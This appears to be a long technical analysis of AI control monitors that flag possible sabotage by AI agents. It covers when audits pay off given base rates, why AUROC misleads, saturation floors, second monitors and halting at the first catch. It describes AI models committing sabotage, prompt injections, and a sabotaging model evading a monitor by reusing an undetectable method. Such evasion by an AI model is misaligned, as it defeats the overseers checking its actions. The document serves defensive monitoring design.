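| Base rate | Precision | Residual rate | Audit nothing if *L* is below | Audit everything if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,980 | $2,100 | $198,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 198,000 | $200,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 19.8 million | $20 million | $1.98 billion |

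In every row, the upper limit is about a hundred times the lower one. The ratio is roughly the odds ratio, *H*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *H*)], which is 99 here and doesn't depend on *s*. A change in the base rate therefore moves both limits by about the same factor. If *L* is $1 million, the operator is inside the range only in the middle row. If sabotage is five times rarer than that row assumes, acting on the flags saves nothing, and if it is twenty times more common, auditing everything is cheaper.

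If 1 in 1,000 actions is sabotage, a million actions include 1,000 acts of sabotage. Auditing only the flagged actions would miss 500 of them and lose $500 million, whereas auditing every action would cost $100 million. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, ten million actions include one act of sabotage on average, and the operator would spend $10 million auditing flagged actions for an even chance of preventing a $1 million loss.

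A different threshold can restore some of the value. At 1 in 1,000, the best threshold in the bell-curve model flags 43% of honest actions and catches 98% of the sabotage, which reduces the total expense to $59 million. A team that can't check 430,000 actions can't use this threshold or audit everything, so a limited budget changes the answer in this range. At 1 in 10 million, the best threshold flags only about 180 honest actions in ten million and catches 3.6% of the sabotage. *V* is then 0.018, a saving of about $18,000 on an expected loss of $1 million. That is less than a fifth of a cent per action, and the model doesn't include the cost of running the monitor. If the monitor is a large language model, the saving might not cover the computing bill.

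In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) worked out both zones for intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for break-ins. They consider a detector similar to one from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and assume that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions are intrusions, the administrator should ignore every alarm. If more than about 7 in 1,000 are, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion. Between those rates, the alarms are worth following.

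That range spans a factor of about 100,000, compared with 100 for the monitor in the table. It is wider mainly because the strictest of the administrator's five settings detects 60% of intrusions with only two false alarms per 100,000 sessions, which makes the detector useful to almost anyone. Being able to choose among the five settings also widens the range a little.

### Intrusion alarms and the base rate

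The best-known warning about rare events and false alarms, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), comes from the same field. It describes a hypothetical small site with a few dozen users, whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day each affect ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of the running example.

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. Lowering the hit rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms, and that one should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions expected.

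Axelsson then compares published test results with a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so about 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been genuine. A few came close to the target, including the best performer in the DARPA evaluation. But the detectors in that evaluation did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Axelsson also suspected that their false-alarm rates were low only because the ordinary traffic in the test resembled the training data.

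The target depends on a judgement about people. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon ignore a detector if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he cited research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills. The cost-loss rule allows much lower precision. A precision of 2% is enough whenever an intrusion costs more than fifty times as much as a check, and in the running example a precision forty times lower than that is enough.

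The cost-loss model can still account for the human problem, because auditors who miss sabotage lower *L*. Suppose an act of sabotage would do $1 million of damage, and auditors who have reviewed thousands of false alarms recognise only 15% of the real cases. *L* is then $150,000, which is below the $200,000 limit at the 1% false-alarm rate, so the audits now cost more than they save.

### What the AUROC leaves out

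By Rousson and Zumbrunn's rule for the best operating point, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the slope of the ROC curve exceeds

*k* = [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × [*r*/(1 − *r*)]

In the running example, *k* is 10. The slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of the score there, which is how many times more probable that score is under sabotage than under honest work.

When *s* is less than *r*, the monitor has value only if the curve rises steeply enough from the bottom left corner that *H*/*F* exceeds *k* at some point. This is equivalent to requiring precision > *r*. At the 1% false-alarm rate, *H*/*F* is 50, so the monitor easily meets this condition.

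*H* can't exceed 1, so no operating point with *F* above 1/*k* can have any value. In the running example, this rules out every point to the right of *F* = 10%. If 1 in 10 million actions is sabotage and the costs stay the same, *k* is about 1,000, and only the leftmost 0.1% of the graph matters. That strip can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC, so two monitors whose AUROCs agree to two decimal places could perform very differently in the only region the operator can use.

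A monitor with a poor AUROC can also be valuable. Ulvila and Gaffney consider a proposed detector that would analyse a program's code and never raise a false alarm, and suppose that it would catch 30% of attacks. If it could not distinguish the other 70% from harmless activity, its AUROC would be only 0.65. Its alarms would still be worth answering no matter how rare attacks were, and *V* would be 0.30 for every user with *r* above *s*. Ulvila and Gaffney reject AUROC as a measure of a detector's effectiveness and recommend expected cost instead.

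The AUROC can even rise without changing what the auditors see. In the fourteen-action example, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.80. Adding 90 trivially harmless actions that all score 0 raises it to 0.98, because every sabotage action scores higher than they do. At a threshold of 60, however, the auditors still get the same five actions, three of them sabotage.

*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) reports this effect in real forecasts. Its machine-learning models had average AUROCs above 0.9 for all three hazards, but many of the storms in the data were obviously not going to become severe. The rarer hazards had higher AUROCs because the storms that produced them were even easier to tell apart from the harmless ones. An AI agent's log is probably similar, since agents mostly list files and run tests.

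Weather forecasters distinguish a forecast's quality, meaning how well it agrees with what happens, from its value to a user. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, note that a large improvement in quality may add no value, while a small one may add a lot. For rare sabotage, the improvements that matter are at the top of the ranking. A high AUROC is weak evidence of good performance there. Gao's probes had AUROCs of about 0.95 but caught only 64% and 72% of their target cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms, which is already a lenient setting for rare events.

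### Does a stricter threshold always help?

In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at a score *x* is exp(2.33*x* − 2.71), which grows without limit as *x* increases. However large *k* is, the ratio exceeds *k* at high enough scores, so some strict threshold always has at least a little value. This is why the monitor could still save $18,000 when sabotage was 1 in 10 million.

That result depends on the far tails of the two curves, where hardly anyone has data. Suppose the sabotage scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, and a mean of 2.01 instead of 2.33. The AUROC is still 0.95, but the honest scores now spread out more than the sabotage scores, so the likelihood ratio peaks at about 74 and then falls. The monitor is still useful to an operator with a *k* of 10, but no threshold has any value for one with a *k* of 1,000.

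In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, raising the alarm threshold did not steadily improve how well human auditors distinguished sabotaged assignments from honest ones. At the 54% threshold, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate (*H*/*F*) was about 1.7. At 70%, auditors flagged twelve of 55 sabotaged assignments and ten of 49 honest ones, and the ratio fell to 1.1. Only two assignments received a sabotage probability of 90% or more, and both were sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues sensibly decline to conclude that a 90% threshold would have perfect precision. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold were 6%, auditors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 49 honest assignments.

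### When honest actions share the top score

The bell-curve model also assumes that scores never tie. Real monitors often use a short scale, and many honest actions can get the highest possible score. Pramod and colleagues call the share of honest actions that do so the "saturation floor". Unless the monitor flags nothing, its threshold must flag every action with that score, so its false-alarm rate can't go below the floor.

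Suppose a monitor gives its top score to 30% of sabotage and 0.2% of honest work, a likelihood ratio of 150. The operator has a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, with audits at $100 and losses of $10,000. The required slope is

*k* = 99,999 × (0.01/0.99) ≈ 1,010

Out of a million actions, about 2,000 honest ones and three acts of sabotage get the top score. Auditing them costs about $200,000 and prevents $30,000 in losses. No score is higher, so the operator can't raise the threshold further without switching the monitor off.

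Lowering the threshold doesn't help either. Suppose the monitor ranks all the remaining acts of sabotage above all the remaining honest actions, which gives it an AUROC of 0.998. To catch all ten acts, the operator would also have to audit the 2,000 honest actions at the top. The audits would cost $201,000 and avert $100,000 in losses. The best policy is to audit nothing, so the monitor adds no value despite its nearly perfect AUROC.

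More generally, if the saturation floor is above 1/*k*, no threshold adds value, however well the monitor ranks everything else. This limit is 10% in the running example and 0.1% if 1 in 10 million actions is sabotage.

Pramod and colleagues found floors far above both limits. They tested monitors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and on prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. On prompt injections, one monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks could not get its false-alarm rate below 63%, and another could not get below 86%. Both had AUROCs close to 0.5 on that test, which would have given an operator plenty of warning. The floor depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. On decomposition attacks, the same two monitors had AUROCs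 of about 0.95 and caught about 95% of the harmful cases with false-alarm rates below 10%.

A third design, which used one model to read untrusted content and another to give the verdict, had the problem on decomposition attacks. It gave about a quarter of harmless conversations the maximum score. Pramod and colleagues attribute most of this to the first model's summary, which biased the second model toward high scores.

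A floor of 0.2% is much harder to notice. The benchmark has 583 harmless conversations for decomposition attacks and 947 for prompt injections, so it would mean one or two false alarms in each set. That would easily meet the benchmark's 10% limit on false alarms, but it could make a monitor worthless for an operator who faces very rare sabotage.

Honest actions may get the highest scores because they involve suspicious material. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks usually scored the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10. An agent that honestly reports a leaked password or investigates a break-in might get similar scores, and such cases would crowd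 the top of the ranking, where an operator looks for sabotage.

Recalibrating the scores can't solve this. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the point about tools that predict whether a US defendant will be arrested for a violent crime before trial. Relabelling scores while keeping their order leaves the same people above each threshold, so the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the ratio between them stay the same. With calibrated scores, an operator could see that a top score means a 0.15% chance of sabotage, which is too low to make the audit worthwhile, but still couldn't separate the three acts of sabotage from the 2,000 honest actions.

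Pollanen's inequality for the likelihood ratio is the condition *H*/*F* > *k*, with a target precision in place of *r*. At a base rate of 3%, the ratio must be at least 32 for a "high risk" label to be right half the time, but published evidence suggests that current tools reach about 2 to 6. Pollanen chose the 50% target by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not". An operator can usually accept a far lower precision, because checking a command is much less drastic than locking someone up. In the running example, 50% precision would take a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, but the cost-loss rule requires only 10.

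More information about the tied actions does help. Averaging several scores from the same monitor, as Pramod and colleagues do with the models they run themselves, can separate actions that always get a 10 from those that sometimes get a 9. A second monitor can help more. If the two monitors err independently and the operator audits only what both flag, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second monitor with a ratio of 7 would raise the example's ratio from 150 to 1,050, just enough to exceed 1,010.

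Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that adding a second, weaker detector to the one in their example would lower the base rate at which alarms become worth answering from about 7 in 100 million to 4 in 100 billion. But they assume the two detectors are independent, and two language models that both flag refusals would not be independent.

### When a correct alarm saves too little

In the analysis so far, a false alarm only wastes an audit. But many systems respond to an alarm by stopping or redirecting whatever they are monitoring, so a false alarm can spoil work that was going well. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robot arms controlled by OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitors were meant to predict when an attempt at a task would fail.

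The researchers ran 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the simulation at regular intervals. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states, either letting the robot carry on or using a scripted recovery in which it released its grip, pulled back and tried again. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any saved state from which carrying on met a 50% standard for success. Adding the scripted recovery raised that to 34. The other 32 never met the standard with either response, so even a perfectly accurate alarm would have left no good way to save those attempts.

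An operator can also stop the attempt, reset the robot and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when this is cheaper than never intervening. With their symbols changed to match those used here, the break-even false-alarm rate is

*F*\* = *H* × [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × *c*(*T* − *t*) / (1 + *A* − *cu*)

Here *s* is the share of attempts that would fail, and *H* is the share of those that the monitor flags. Costs are measured in resets, and each simulation step costs *c*. If a failing attempt would run until step *T* and the alarm comes at step *t*, a correct alarm saves only the cost of the remaining steps, *c*(*T* − *t*), because a failed attempt needs a reset anyway. A false alarm costs a reset plus *A*, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the cost of the *u* steps that the interrupted attempt still needed.

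For a monitor that counted how long the robot had gone without making progress, the figures for OpenVLA-OFT were as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, *s* | 13.7% |
| Failures flagged, *H* | 87.9% |
| Saving from a correct alarm | 0.09 resets |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1.24 resets |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, *F*\* | 1.0% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% |

These rates imply a precision of about 66%, far higher than any in the running example. But a false alarm costs about 14 times as much as a correct one saves, so the equivalent of *r* is about 0.93, and an alarm would have to be right about 93% of the time to be worth acting on. Following this monitor raised the cost of each completed task by 0.08 resets, or 28%, compared with leaving the robot alone. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would add value only if its false-alarm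 rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the controller and on when the false alarms came.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the usual ways of judging monitors with this cost test. They applied five measures of detection or timing, including three versions of the AUROC, to 15 combinations of a monitor and an evaluation set. The results were favourable in 61 of these 75 tests, but none of the 15 combinations had a reliably lower cost than never intervening. The tests overlap, so neither the 75 results nor the 15 are independent. A fake monitor with access to the true outcomes passed the cost test every time, which shows that it was possible to pass.

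The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost, instead of aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data, because the cost calculation had found that the best policy for those monitors was never to act.

Some of the high AUROCs were an artifact of the test. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time had an AUROC of 1.0 on whole attempts. Controlling for time reduced the progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) describes a related problem with coding agents, where a predictor of failure can get a high AUROC by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. It proposes also computing the AUROC within each task. A sabotage monitor's AUROC could be inflated in the same way if most of the sabotage in its test set came from certain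 kinds of task.

The 2.0% to 3.3% limit doesn't carry over to AI control. In the running example, one hit is worth about 10,000 false alarms, whereas in the robot tests one false alarm cancelled out the value of 14 hits. This difference is partly offset by how rare sabotage is: it makes up one action in 100,000, while the robots failed in about one attempt in eight. The required slope *k* is about 87 for the progress monitor and 10 for the running example, so the operator of the AI monitor can tolerate more false alarms, up to a rate of 10% if detection is perfect. The robot experiments also took place entirely in simulation, with costs that the researchers chose, and the robots weren't trying to avoid detection.

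The method still applies to AI agents, and the choice of response still matters. An operator who shuts down an agent at every flag and discards its work faces costs closer to those of a robot reset than those of a quick audit. If alarms are too expensive to act on, a gentler response may help more than a better monitor. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the robot monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was still not enough to show that any of them saved money with the two controllers at full strength. A higher base rate of failure can also help. When the researchers deliberately weakened a controller so that it failed more often, one monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

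Language-model agents can be just as sensitive to interruptions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted whether an agent would fail at a task with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On a set of research questions, even the best intervention reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%. For another, GLM-4.7, the best intervention made no difference.

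Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates, the share of failing attempts that intervention rescues and the share of successful attempts that it ruins. Intervention helps only if

failure rate > ruined / (rescued + ruined)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of the tasks that would otherwise have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded. Intervention would therefore help only if the failure rate without it exceeded 82%. The rate was 89%, and in the full test intervention helped slightly, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the main comparison. The rule has the same form as Richardson's *x*/(*x* + *y*), with harm to good cases in the numerator. Fifty tasks were enough for the pilot because failures were common, but they would be too few to estimate the corresponding rates for real sabotage.

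If the benefit of responding varies from case to case, a monitor that ranks actions well by their risk of failure may still rank them poorly by how much a response would help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared a predictor trained on whether an agent would fail with one trained on how much an intervention would help, keeping everything else the same. On household tasks, the average loss from choosing the wrong response was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks.

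For an AI control monitor, the corresponding score would estimate the loss that an audit would avert, which depends on timing as well as on the probability of sabotage. Pramod and colleagues found that most of their monitors caught 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, but the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack in only 14% to 50% of cases. Most of the other flags came too early, when an auditor might have found nothing wrong and let the agent continue. A late flag can be just as useless, as with the copied customer records. Auditing a doubtful command before it runs may therefore avert more loss than auditing almost certain sabotage after it has happened.

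## How much is the information in a monitor's score worth?

A monitor costs money to run whether or not it catches anything. To decide whether it is worth the price, an operator can compare the average result of decisions made with the monitor's score to the average result of decisions made without it. The difference is the value of the information in the score.

*The Value of Information in War* explains the idea with an umbrella example. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, and an umbrella costs $25. Going without one has an expected loss of $50, so without a forecast it is best to buy the umbrella. With a perfect forecast, you would buy it only when it was going to rain, at an average cost of $2.50. The forecast is worth the difference between $25 and $2.50, which is $22.50.

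Now suppose the forecast is imperfect and gives a 6% chance of rain half the time and a 14% chance the other half. Both figures are accurate, but an umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance is above 5%, so you would buy it either way and the forecast is worth nothing. A signal has value only if at least one of its possible readings would change the choice.

The usual reference for this theory is *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard of Stanford. Howard imagined a company bidding for a construction contract and worked out how much it should pay to learn the lowest competing bid in advance. He complained that information in Claude Shannon's theory depends only on probabilities, so losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. Howard wasn't the first to put a price on information, as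 *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 book by Robert Schlaifer for the basic definition.

### What a monitor may cost

Health economists use the same theory to decide whether a clinical trial is worth running. *Expected Value of Sample Information* defines the expected value of perfect information as

E[max NB(*d*, *θ*)] − max E[NB(*d*, *θ*)]

where NB is the net benefit of decision *d* when the unknown quantity is *θ*, and each maximum is over the possible decisions. In the first term you choose after learning *θ*, and in the second you choose before. For a monitor, *θ* is whether the action is sabotage and *d* is whether to audit it. With expenses in place of benefits, the definition becomes

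value of perfect information = min(*sL*, *C*) − *sC*

In the running example, perfect information is worth $10 minus a tenth of a cent, or about $10 per action. More research can be worthwhile only if it costs less than perfect information would be worth, and the same is true of monitors. A monitor that costs more than $10 per action to run can't pay for itself, however accurate it is.

A real monitor's score *x* only changes the probability of sabotage, from *s* to some *p*(*x*). The operator then chooses the cheaper of auditing and passing, so

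value of imperfect information = min(*sL*, *C*) − average of min(*p*(*x*)*L*, *C*)

where the average is over all the scores that the monitor gives. Dividing this by the value of perfect information gives the relative value *V* at the best threshold, since *V* is the real monitor's saving as a fraction of a perfect monitor's. There is one difference. *V* can be negative because it describes an operator who follows the flags regardless, whereas free information is never worth less than nothing to someone who can ignore it.

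With the costs of the running example, the two values per action are as follows.

| Base rate | Perfect monitor | Bell-curve monitor at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $99.90 | $41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10.00 | $4.14 |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.10 | $0.0018 |

The values in the first column never exceed the $100 cost of an audit, because an operator can always get certainty by auditing. So even an operator who doesn't know the base rate should not pay more than $100 per action for the information.

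Actual running costs can be far lower. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, estimates that a language-model judge costs $0.0003 per step at the prices of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. If that judge performed as well as the bell-curve monitor, it would be worth almost 14,000 times its cost in the running example and about six times its cost at the lowest base rate in the table. At that base rate, a larger model that reread a long transcript before each action, at a cent a time, would cost more than it was worth. In the other cases, the auditors cost far more than the monitor.

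These figures assume an operator who cares only about average expense. For other operators, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines the value of information in two ways, as the increase in expected utility or as the buying price, which is the most the operator should pay for it. The paper advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. The buying price also seems more useful here because an operator can compare it directly with the monitor's bill.

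### Can one monitor be better for every operator?

A monitor's value depends on the operator's costs, but sometimes one monitor is at least as good as another whatever the costs are. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies when this happens. An "experiment" is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state, so a suspicion score counts as one. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, for any choice of actions and losses, it can achieve every set of expected losses that the other can.

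Blackwell compared this with a second relation, in which someone who sees only the first experiment's result could imitate the other experiment by adding random noise. If so, the first experiment is more informative. He also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as sabotage and honest work. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that with two states, experiments can be compared using only the two kinds of error. For monitors, this means comparing ROC curves. Suppose operators can also choose at random between two thresholds, which fills in any dents in a curve. Then one monitor is at least as good as another for everyone exactly when its curve is nowhere below the other's.

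A yes/no alarm is a coarser version of the score behind it, so the score is worth at least as much to every operator. That is the general reason why Wilks's users did better with probabilities than with warnings. But many pairs of monitors have curves that cross. The two bell-curve monitors discussed earlier, one with equally spread scores and one with more tightly bunched sabotage scores, both have an AUROC of 0.95. Their relative values at the best thresholds are:

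| Operator's cost-loss ratio | Equal spread | Bunched sabotage scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the base rate | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Equal to the base rate | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| A tenth of the base rate | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Neither monitor is better in Blackwell's sense, so an operator has to know roughly where *r* lies relative to *s* before choosing between them.

Blackwell also showed that if one experiment can imitate another, it remains at least as informative when each is combined with the same independent third experiment. Replacing a monitor with a more informative one is therefore safe if the second monitor used alongside it makes errors that are independent of both. If the errors aren't independent, a weaker monitor whose mistakes differ from those of the second monitor may be the better choice.

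### When is a second monitor worth calling?

Suppose a second monitor is more accurate on its own terms but costs *m* per call. The operator has seen the first score and now thinks the action is sabotage with probability *p*. There are three options:

| Option | Expected expense |
|---|---|
| Let the action through | *pL* |
| Audit it | *C* |
| Call the second monitor, and audit if it flags | *m* + *C*[*pH*₂ + (1 − *p*)*F*₂] + *Lp*(1 − *H*₂) |

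Doctors have the same three options when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for this choice. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only in between. Comparing the third row of the table with the first two gives the thresholds for a second monitor:

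*p*(low) = (*m* + *F*₂*C*) / [*H*₂(*L* − *C*) + *F*₂*C*]

*p*(high) = [(1 − *F*₂)*C* − *m*] / [(1 − *H*₂)(*L* − *C*) + (1 − *F*₂)*C*]

A second monitor might cost $1 per call, flag 80% of sabotage and 5% of honest actions, and err independently of the first. A flag from it would multiply the odds of sabotage by 16, and a pass would multiply them by about 0.21. In the running example, an audit is worthwhile when the probability of sabotage is above 1 in 10,000. A flag can raise the probability above that threshold only if it was already above 1 in 160,000, and a pass can lower it below the threshold only if it was under about 1 in 2,100. Outside this range, the second monitor can't change the decision, so it would be useless even if free. The $1 price raises the lower limit to about 1 in 133,000 and barely affects the upper one.

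In the bell-curve model, 85% of honest actions score too low for the second monitor to be worth calling. Another 0.24% of honest actions and 31% of the sabotage score so high that they should go straight to audit. Calling the second monitor on the actions in between considerably changes the totals for a million actions.

| | First monitor alone | With the second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the second monitor | 0 | 146,000 |
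| Audits | 15,700 | 9,700 |
| Sabotage caught, of 10 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Total expense | $5.9 million | $3.3 million |

The operator spends $146,000 on calls, catches more sabotage and needs fewer auditors. Above a price of about $75 per call, the range between the thresholds disappears and the second monitor is never worth calling. That price is almost exactly the cost of an audit multiplied by *H*₂ − *F*₂.

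The second monitor receives only the actions that got ambiguous scores from the first. If it also gives those actions ambiguous scores, its actual rates will be worse than 80% and 5%, and the gain will be smaller. An operator should measure the rates on actions in that range, not on a whole test set.

The two thresholds can also rule out tests that are worth running. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, notes that Pauker and Kassirer's method gives each test one fixed pair of error rates, although many tests return a graded result and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. If the second monitor also returns a score, with bell curves that give the same 80% and 5% rates at one cutoff, the operator can use a stricter cutoff for less suspicious actions. The lower threshold then falls from 1 in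 133,000 to about 1 in 310,000.

*StepShield* has a two-stage design of this kind, but with fixed limits. A free set of rules gives each step a confidence, and only steps between 0.40 and 0.80 go to the language-model judge. In the test set, 25.8% of steps fell in that range, which reduces the cost of judging a million steps from $300 to $77. In the running example, one extra missed act of sabotage in 4.5 billion steps would cancel out this saving. The limits are far too high for that example. If the confidences were probabilities, the operator should audit a step at 0.40 without waiting for the judge, and should call the judge on many steps that the rules would pass.

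### When all the actions come from one model

So far, each action has had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sabotage regardless of what happened before, so auditing one action reveals nothing about the next. But the actions in a deployment usually come from the same model, and it is uncertain whether that model is willing to sabotage anything.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model commits sabotage at all, and that if it does, one in every 1,000 of its actions is sabotage. The average base rate is still 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of acts in a million actions is still ten. But the actual number is now either zero or about 1,000, and one confirmed catch proves that the model is in the second case.

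This example uses a monitor that flags 0.1% of honest actions and 22% of sabotage, a threshold chosen for an audit team that can check only about one action in 1,000. It assumes that audits are immediate and never wrong, and that the operator can halt the deployment at no cost. Each act of sabotage then has a 22% chance of being caught and ending the deployment. On average, the first catch takes 1/0.22, or about 4.5, acts of sabotage, so the monitor misses about 3.5.

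| Policy | Acts missed if the model sabotages | Expected expense over both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Audit flags and carry on after a catch | 780 | $7.9 million |
| Audit flags and halt at the first catch | 3.5 | $0.13 million |

Halting raises *V* from 0.21 to 0.99 with the same monitor, threshold and audits. Analysing one action at a time would miss most of this saving, because it counts only the loss each audit averts directly.

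However, an early catch isn't worth as much as preventing 1,000 acts of sabotage, because the monitor would probably have caught another one soon. Missing the current act costs $1 million, plus $1 million for each of the 3.5 further misses expected before the next catch. The total is *L*/*H*, or about $4.5 million, which lowers the probability at which an audit is worthwhile from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 45,000.

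Finding no sabotage is also evidence about the model. If the rate of sabotage stays constant, 20,000 actions without a confirmed catch reduce the chance that the model is a saboteur from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. At some point, further audits are no longer worth their cost.

The value of a monitor's score depends on what the operator would do without it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that 5 of their 15 combinations of robot monitor and evaluation set reliably beat raising alarms at random at the same rate, but none reliably beat never intervening. The baseline matters just as much in AI control, because an operator can learn about a model from audits alone. Manufacturers learn about batches of goods in a similar way, by inspecting items. *Optimal Inspection Policy in Sequential Screening* analyses inspectors who check one item at a time and decide after each whether to check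 another or reject the rest of the lot. Like an AI operator, these inspectors update their view of the whole from each item they check, although they never accept an unchecked item and the operator lets most actions through unchecked.

With 1,000 audits and no monitor, the operator would do best to audit the first 1,000 actions. A sabotaging model would commit no sabotage in those actions 37% of the time, and the expected expense would be about $3.8 million. The monitor saves $3.6 million of that, still more than the $2.1 million it saves when the operator carries on after catching sabotage. But if auditors could check the first 4,600 actions, the expected expense without a monitor would be only $0.56 million, and no monitor could save more than that. Action-by-action analysis therefore understates this monitor's value when auditors are scarce, and overstates it when they are plentiful and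 the model sabotages at a steady rate from the start.

The assumption that audits are never wrong matters most for the 99% of models that are honest. Each of them produces about 1,000 flagged actions. If auditors mistook one in 1,000 of these actions for sabotage, the operator would halt 63% of honest deployments. Having a second auditor, whose errors were independent of the first's, check each confirmed catch would reduce that to 0.1%. Missing real sabotage does less damage. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors fully identified the flaw 17% of the time. If auditors recognised sabotage at that rate, a sabotaging model would get away with about 26 acts before the first confirmed catch, many more than 3.5 but far fewer than 780.

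Delay adds losses in proportion to its length. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, counts the time between an event and the response to it among the costs of an information system. In this example, if an audit result arrives 10,000 actions late, the model commits about ten more acts of sabotage in the meantime. Waiting for evidence also adds losses when audits are scarce. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies how quickly someone can detect a rise in a system's error rate when checking a case costs money and only a share *b* of cases can be checked. When waiting and gathering evidence take comparable time, a rule that decides when to check using only the results of past checks takes about 1/*b* rounds longer than one that uses free signals to trigger intensive checking, which is about 1,000 actions at one audit per 1,000 actions.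 Alarms in that scheme depend only on the checks, much as the operator here halts only after an audit has confirmed sabotage.

If halting is expensive, the operator can keep the model running and audit every remaining action for about $100 million. Halting is better if it costs less than that, or if there aren't enough auditors. Either way, catching the model is useful only if it would otherwise have done more harm. A model that attempts sabotage just twice, for example, gets away with 1.4 acts on average if the operator halts it at the first catch and 1.6 otherwise.

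The weakest assumption is that each act has an independent 22% chance of being flagged. A model may use the same method every time, and the monitor may be unable to detect it. Suppose the monitor misses every act by one in ten sabotaging models and catches slightly more from the other nine, so that the average hit rate is still 22%. The expected number of missed acts then rises from 3.5 to about 103, almost all of them by the models that the monitor can't detect. To estimate how well halting would work, the operator therefore needs to know how much the hit rate varies between kinds of sabotage, as well as its average.

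Auditing some actions at random, whatever their scores, gives the operator a chance of catching a model like that. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* likewise keeps a second channel, based on past checks, for risks that rise without any change in the free signals. But with so few audits, this is a weak safeguard. Even if the team spent all its time on random checks, spread evenly over the deployment, a sabotaging model would get away with about 630 of its 1,000 acts on average.

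## How should the threshold be set when audits are limited?

An operator with enough auditors should check every action whose probability of sabotage exceeds *r*. If there are too few auditors to check all of these actions, the operator has to set the threshold above *r* and leave some of them unchecked.

### The best threshold without a limit

A monitor gives a score rather than a probability, so the cost-loss rule has to be translated. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action with score *x* is sabotage are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that score:

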